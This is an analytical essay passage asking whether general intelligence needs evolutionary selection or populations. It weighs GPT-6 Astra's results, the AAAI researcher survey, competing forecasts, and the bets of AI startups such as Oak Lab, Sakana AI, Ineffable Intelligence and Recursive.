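
OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks GPT-6 Astra might be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports the announcement alongside OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a major milestone but doesn't claim that it is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

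The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that researchers have no generally accepted test of general intelligence. For example, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores for comparison, it's hard to say how far the lower scores fall short of human performance.

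The AGI Society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. OpenAI credited a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to an internal model more capable than Astra. The October mathematics and the 3-SAT algorithm also came from unreleased models, so none of these results count towards Astra's generality.

Astra is close enough to general intelligence, as defined here, that reasonable people disagree about whether it qualifies. If it does, it is a strong counterexample to the population claim, since OpenAI credits its abilities to pretraining and reinforcement learning, neither of which needs a breeding population. It would be an almost equally strong counterexample to the open-environment claim if its predecessors had not been in public use for years.

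### What the models still lack

The first gap is learning after deployment. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns on the job has to fit into its notes and the text in front of it. When Astra had to rely on its own notes, its score fell from almost 100% to 62.7% at best, even in games that take a person minutes. A job involves months of small lessons about colleagues, customers and past mistakes, many of which nobody would think to write down.

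In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, technical head of the AI company Zyphra, described how progress might disappoint. Models could become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap between training and reality would keep them from doing as well elsewhere, and learning on the job would remain unsolved. This is a modern form of the claim that general intelligence requires open environments. Millidge thought the outcome unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said that models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check themselves well enough.

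Tasks with no clear answer are also hard to check. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI will be more loosely specified and harder to judge than competition mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempted proofs for ten research-level problems and notes that even these are hard to verify without expert review. Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, makes this much easier in mathematics. Nobody has an equivalent for a business strategy or a novel, and the gains from self-play with a model as judge were modest.

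Closing either gap does not obviously require a population. A company could keep training a single deployed model on its own experience, though it would have to prevent new lessons from overwriting old ones. For tasks with no clear answer, the company would need a better source of feedback. This feedback could come from a real environment, which would support part of the claim about open environments, or from people and other models that have learned to judge the work.

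### Two forecasts

Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that progress from scaling up models on passive data would soon level off. Models have improved enormously since then, but developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning and gave models more time to think, so the improvement doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

A fair test would compare successive models straight after pretraining, before any rewards. If those versions had stopped improving around 2024, Hughes and colleagues would be right about passive data. They deserve some credit for recommending that models imitate the scientific method, which Claude did to some extent with its 650 failed ideas. But they presented this as a route to open-ended systems, and most of the reinforcement learning described so far used tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A large but closed set of checkable tasks may be enough to teach a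 model how to investigate.

Another forecast, from 2025, was much more pessimistic. It rated a system as more intelligent the fewer times it failed before succeeding at a task, and as autonomous if the average and variance of its number of failures were both finite. Extrapolating from the models of the time, the forecast estimated that general tasks would require a model with 10²⁶ parameters. The chips to hold such a model would have cost ten million times Apple's market value, and it would have taken 70 years of steady hardware improvement to make the model practical.

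The models of 2026 are far smaller than that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word, so a run of 10²⁷ operations, about the largest known, could train a network with 10²⁶ parameters on fewer than two words. Yet Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person to learn most of the levels in a set of new games. Developers changed the training and gave the models better ways to use their memory, and failures fell much faster than the forecast trend, which assumed that developers would keep making the same kind of model bigger.

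That doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because its standard is severe. If the chance that a system needs more than k failures is 1/k, it gets nine tasks in ten right within ten failures, but its average number of failures is infinite because a few tasks take a huge number. ARC Prize's games can't rule out such rare cases across all human work. But the result does make 10²⁶ a poor guide to how large a useful general learner has to be.

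### Do the models inherit past selection?

Defenders of the evolutionary view can accept all of these results. Their best reply is that gradient descent trained the models on text that only selection could have produced. Biological evolution built brains that could reason and speak. Over thousands of years, people then tried many ideas, kept the ones that worked and taught them to their children. A mathematics textbook contains methods that survived centuries of criticism, and almost none of the dead ends. A network that learns to predict such a book copies the results of that search without having to run it. On this view, pretraining inherits from evolution and is not an alternative to it.

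Much of this is right, and it is consistent with pretraining needing little compute compared with evolution and with AlphaStar's reliance on human games. It also applies to reinforcement learning, because people wrote the problems, the answers and the programs that check them. In Campbell's terms, the text substitutes for the environment and lets a model skip most of the blind trials.

The models have produced results that were not in their training text, but they may have learned from that text how to produce them. Many books taught techniques for inventing algorithms, even though none contained the 3-SAT algorithm. The same may be true of Astra's games. Their rules were new, but human writing describes many people exploring, guessing what causes what and changing their minds. Astra could have learned from it how to investigate, which is more valuable than knowing any particular fact.

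If this reply is correct, though, the claim becomes one about the history of these particular models, not about how engineers must build the next one. Someone who wants a generally intelligent machine can take the text as given and use gradient descent. The population claim was interesting because it predicted that this wouldn't work. The reply also leaves open whether selection was the only possible source of what the text contains, or just the one that Earth happened to have.

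Several experiments could test how much the inheritance matters:

1. Train models of the same size on text with a whole subject removed, or with everything after some date removed, and see how quickly they learn the missing material from a few examples. A model that copes well has learned something more general than the ideas people happened to preserve. If its ability to learn collapses as the text shrinks, it was relying heavily on the inheritance.
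2. Train a network by gradient descent on data that no culture has shaped, such as raw video of nature or the output of random programs, and then give it unfamiliar games. AdA did something similar on a small scale, though in worlds built from parts that people had designed.
3. Give an evolving population the same data and the same amount of computation as that network. If only the population becomes a general learner, selection adds something that gradient descent can't supply from scratch.

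Success in the second experiment would be the most informative result, because it would show that a general learner can arise without a population or human text. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have needed human culture or just more computation, which was also the problem with the simulated worlds.

The models' continued development will also test whether they can only use what selection left in the text. If so, their progress should slow as they exhaust it. Progress in mathematics hasn't slowed yet, perhaps because a proof checker supplies new information with every attempt. A limit inherited from the text would appear first in fields without such a checker.

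## What researchers expect and what companies are betting on

Many researchers have publicly predicted how far current methods will go, and investors have put billions of dollars into companies that hope to improve on them. But those who doubt current methods propose very different alternatives, only some of which resemble evolution.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

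The question asked whether scaling up current AI approaches of any kind would be enough, so someone who expected a larger language model with one new component to succeed could also have answered "unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a verdict on large language models.

The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world.

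AAAI didn't ask whether general intelligence requires selection, a population or an open environment. The closest it came was a question about evolution in the embodied AI section:

| Statement about embodied AI | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Ideas from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy help in developing it | 80% |
| Embodiment is important for the future of AI research | 75% |
| Artificial evolution is a promising route to it | 35% |

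The 35% is only about 50 people. The respondents had chosen to answer questions about embodiment, so they probably favored learning in the real world more than most of their colleagues did. Even so, most of them didn't call evolution promising, and calling a route promising is a much weaker claim than calling it necessary.

The chapter on embodied AI gives a reason to accept the open-environment claim. It argues that a system that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act, because it never gets to try something and see the result. An agent with a body can test its beliefs about what causes what. But the chapter grants that a body is "not strictly necessary" for this. AdA, for example, had no body but tested the hidden rules of its simulated worlds.

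Other answers suggest that many of the doubters had something quite different from evolution in mind. For human-level reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That would give human designers a larger role, which is nearly the opposite of leaving the design to selection.

The respondents might answer differently now. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra learned most of ARC Prize's games in fewer actions than the typical person.

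More recent expert judgements concern other questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This could be because they expect present methods to keep working, but it could also be because of the harm AI already does.

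In November 2026 a 12-person panel convened by Stanford University concluded that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that computing for the largest models costs too much. According to Constantin (2026) in the *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel expects future progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer, none of which requires an evolving population. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also served on the AAAI panel, so its conclusions aren't fully independent of the AAAI survey.

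### What counts as a new approach?

People can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it counts as "scaling current approaches". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether more computing and data will keep making models more capable from the question of whether the resulting capabilities will amount to general intelligence. For example, a model could keep getting better at predicting text for another decade without ever learning a job the way a new employee does.

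*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current paradigm as pretraining on human data followed by fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, which leaves a model with frozen parameters. It counts a research topic as an evolution of that paradigm if a large community is already working on it with the biggest models. "Evolution" here means gradual change by engineers. The paper expects human-level AGI to need some of these evolutions. A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a completely new way of optimising a network.

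By this standard, someone who answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey might still expect developers to reach general intelligence without a paradigm shift. Replacing gradient descent with a breeding population would clearly be a paradigm shift, but continuing to train a model after release might not be, depending on how developers did it.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes three main camps. The first thinks current designs need only more computing power, data and refinement. The second adds reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning. The third thinks AGI requires simulated or real worlds where agents can act and collect new data. Only the third is close to the claim that general intelligence requires open environments, and none is defined by a need for populations.

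### Learning from experience

In April 2025 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that learning from human data was reaching its limits, and that future agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards from the environment instead of from human judgement.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objected to the term "continual learning", saying "All learning is continual." Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

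Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only learn an approximation of it, and must keep updating that approximation. This is a strong form of the open-environment claim, and it leads them to call synthetic data "a big mistake". They disagree with Clune about whether a generated world can replace the real one, since he hoped that algorithms could generate the training environments. Both approaches are among the best-known alternatives to training on fixed human data.

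The essay and the Oak Lab plan are both about a single agent that learns throughout its life, so neither needs a breeding population. But one of the methods Sutton relies on involves some selection. Continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues developed at the University of Alberta, trains a network by ordinary gradient descent while measuring how useful each neuron is. Occasionally it replaces one of the least useful neurons with a new one that has random incoming connections. The new neuron's outgoing connections start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network, and it has some time to become useful before it can be replaced. If the method replaces one neuron in 10,000 at each step, a layer of 1,000 neurons gets a new one about every ten steps.

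This is selection in the narrow sense, on a very small scale inside one network. It is meant to stop the network from gradually losing its ability to learn. Sutton calls the related problem of forgetting earlier skills "totally curable". If he is right, that would help close the gap in learning on the job and slightly support the trial claim, but it would not support the population claim.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, complained in a 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise much worse than people do. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* cites the interview among critiques of language models as a dead end. But a better training method for a single network could improve generalisation, so his complaint isn't an argument for evolution-like selection.

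Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He proposes instead a network that learns to predict how the world will change, in an abstract form that leaves out unimportant details. Engineers can train such a network by gradient descent.

### Sakana AI's search for another paradigm

The Tokyo company Sakana AI, best known for its work with evolutionary algorithms, is more sympathetic to evolution than any of these researchers. In September 2026, it announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to look for alternatives to the current paradigm (Sakana AI, 2026). The company's chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

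Sakana AI points out that living things learn continuously, need far less data to generalise well, and explore out of curiosity. Current systems state falsehoods confidently, do badly in truly new situations and use a lot of energy. Given these differences, the company thinks it would be "surprising if there were no more major breakthroughs left". Astra's results on unfamiliar games weaken the complaint about new situations, at least for small worlds with fixed rules, but they do little to counter the complaints about falsehoods and energy use.

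The company doesn't claim that scaling will fail, but it writes that even if the current paradigm reaches AGI, people would still want systems that learn as efficiently as the brain. This is a claim about the most efficient route to general intelligence, not about what general intelligence requires. The company also warns that a new paradigm may look worse at first, as neural networks did for decades. That is a fair reason not to dismiss a method for doing poorly on today's benchmarks, but it makes the position hard to test, because an idea that will never work looks just as bad in its early years.

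Little of the work Sakana AI lists tests the evolutionary view. One project gives artificial neurons more of the timing and internal structure of real ones. Another replaces backpropagation with predictive coding, a method in which each part of a network adjusts itself using only local information. Sakana AI reports training networks of up to 1,000 layers this way, which is a technical achievement, but predictive coding still works by reducing an error in a single network. The project closest to evolution is the Picbreeder experiment that Earle and colleagues ran, in which language models' choices produced almost no more variety than random choices did.

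### Researchers who expect present methods to go far

In early 2025 the heads of the leading companies were already predicting AGI. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as writing that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Reasonable people now disagree about whether Astra qualifies, so Amodei's date looks much better than most of the AAAI respondents would have expected.

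In his September 2026 debate, Patel asked John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might *not* arrive by 2036. Their answers therefore describe what could go wrong and aren't forecasts. Schulman said that people call a new model AGI when it comes out, but it starts to feel dumb after a month or so of use, and he thinks this cycle could repeat more times than people expect. O'Neill thought much depended on how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody knows that distance. The human brain shows that a learner can use less data and energy, but not how hard it would be to build one starting from current methods.

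Two months later, in the November post "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

AI research has no proof checker, but a computer can measure many of its results, such as how well a small network learns. If Patel is right about research, it may matter less whether present methods lack an essential ingredient, because models built with those methods could find it. The ingredient might even be some kind of evolution. The population claim would then be true of the final system, although models trained by gradient descent had done much of the research needed to build it.

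### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. The London company aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Three of the six people the company hired as co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

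*Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM" and its planned systems as "superlearners". Superlearners that start without human text would be a good test of whether current models depend on the knowledge that selection left in that text. AlphaZero learned without human games, but AlphaStar needed them to learn StarCraft II. The real world allows far more actions than StarCraft II, and most earn no reward, so Ineffable will need a way to make early success likely enough to learn from.

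If the company succeeded with a single agent, that would support learning by trial in a rich environment but would be strong evidence against the claim that a population is needed. If it used a league of agents, they might still learn by gradient descent, as AlphaStar's did.

### Recursive

Recursive, also called Recursive Superintelligence, is closer to the evolutionary view. Richard Socher, its chief executive, founded it with Tim Rocktäschel, Jeff Clune and others. Rocktäschel co-wrote both of the main papers arguing for open-ended exploration, and Clune wrote the 2019 case for AI-generating algorithms and worked on POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The company wants to build AI that improves the next generation of AI. It raised $650 million, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, puts its value at $4.65 billion.

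A model could improve itself through a process like evolution, keeping an archive of varied successors and branching from several of them, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It could also work like an engineer, finding the cause of a weakness and fixing it in a single successor, as Turing hoped an experimenter would. To provide evidence that populations help, the first method would have to do better than the second with the same amount of computing.

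Companies that use current methods are also working on self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. The evaluation organisation METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had recently made two years' progress in one year, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence. Still, the estimate suggests that models trained by gradient descent can already speed up the development of their successors.

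The new companies have less to show so far. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article on the funding of self-improving AI, reported in October that no company had made the full cycle work and that Recursive had published no verifiable result. It counts Ineffable in the same group. Both companies are young, so the lack of results is weak evidence against their ideas, but it means investors are valuing them based on hope and the founders' earlier work.

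### What the money can show

Huxiu counts more than $3 billion invested in self-improving AI over six months, and attributes this partly to investors' worry that pretraining is bringing diminishing returns. But investors can back an idea they think will probably fail. If a company has a 5% chance of being worth $200 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $10 billion. Buying shares at a valuation of $5 billion then looks like a bargain, even though the buyer has a 95% chance of losing everything.

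Some of the investors also profit whichever side is right. Huxiu lists Google and Nvidia among these companies' backers. Google develops its own Gemini models, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will run on Google's cloud with Nvidia's chips. Their investments are therefore weak evidence that Google and Nvidia doubt gradient descent, which runs on the same chips.

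Founders have an obvious reason to say that the largest companies are missing something, since few people would fund a small company to do the same thing with less computing power. But Rocktäschel and Clune made their arguments years before Recursive existed, so their stake in the company can't explain why they first held those views. The largest companies have far more money at stake on the other side. Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 280 times Ineffable's, and its shareholders would lose a lot of money if people widely came to believe that present methods had reached their limit.
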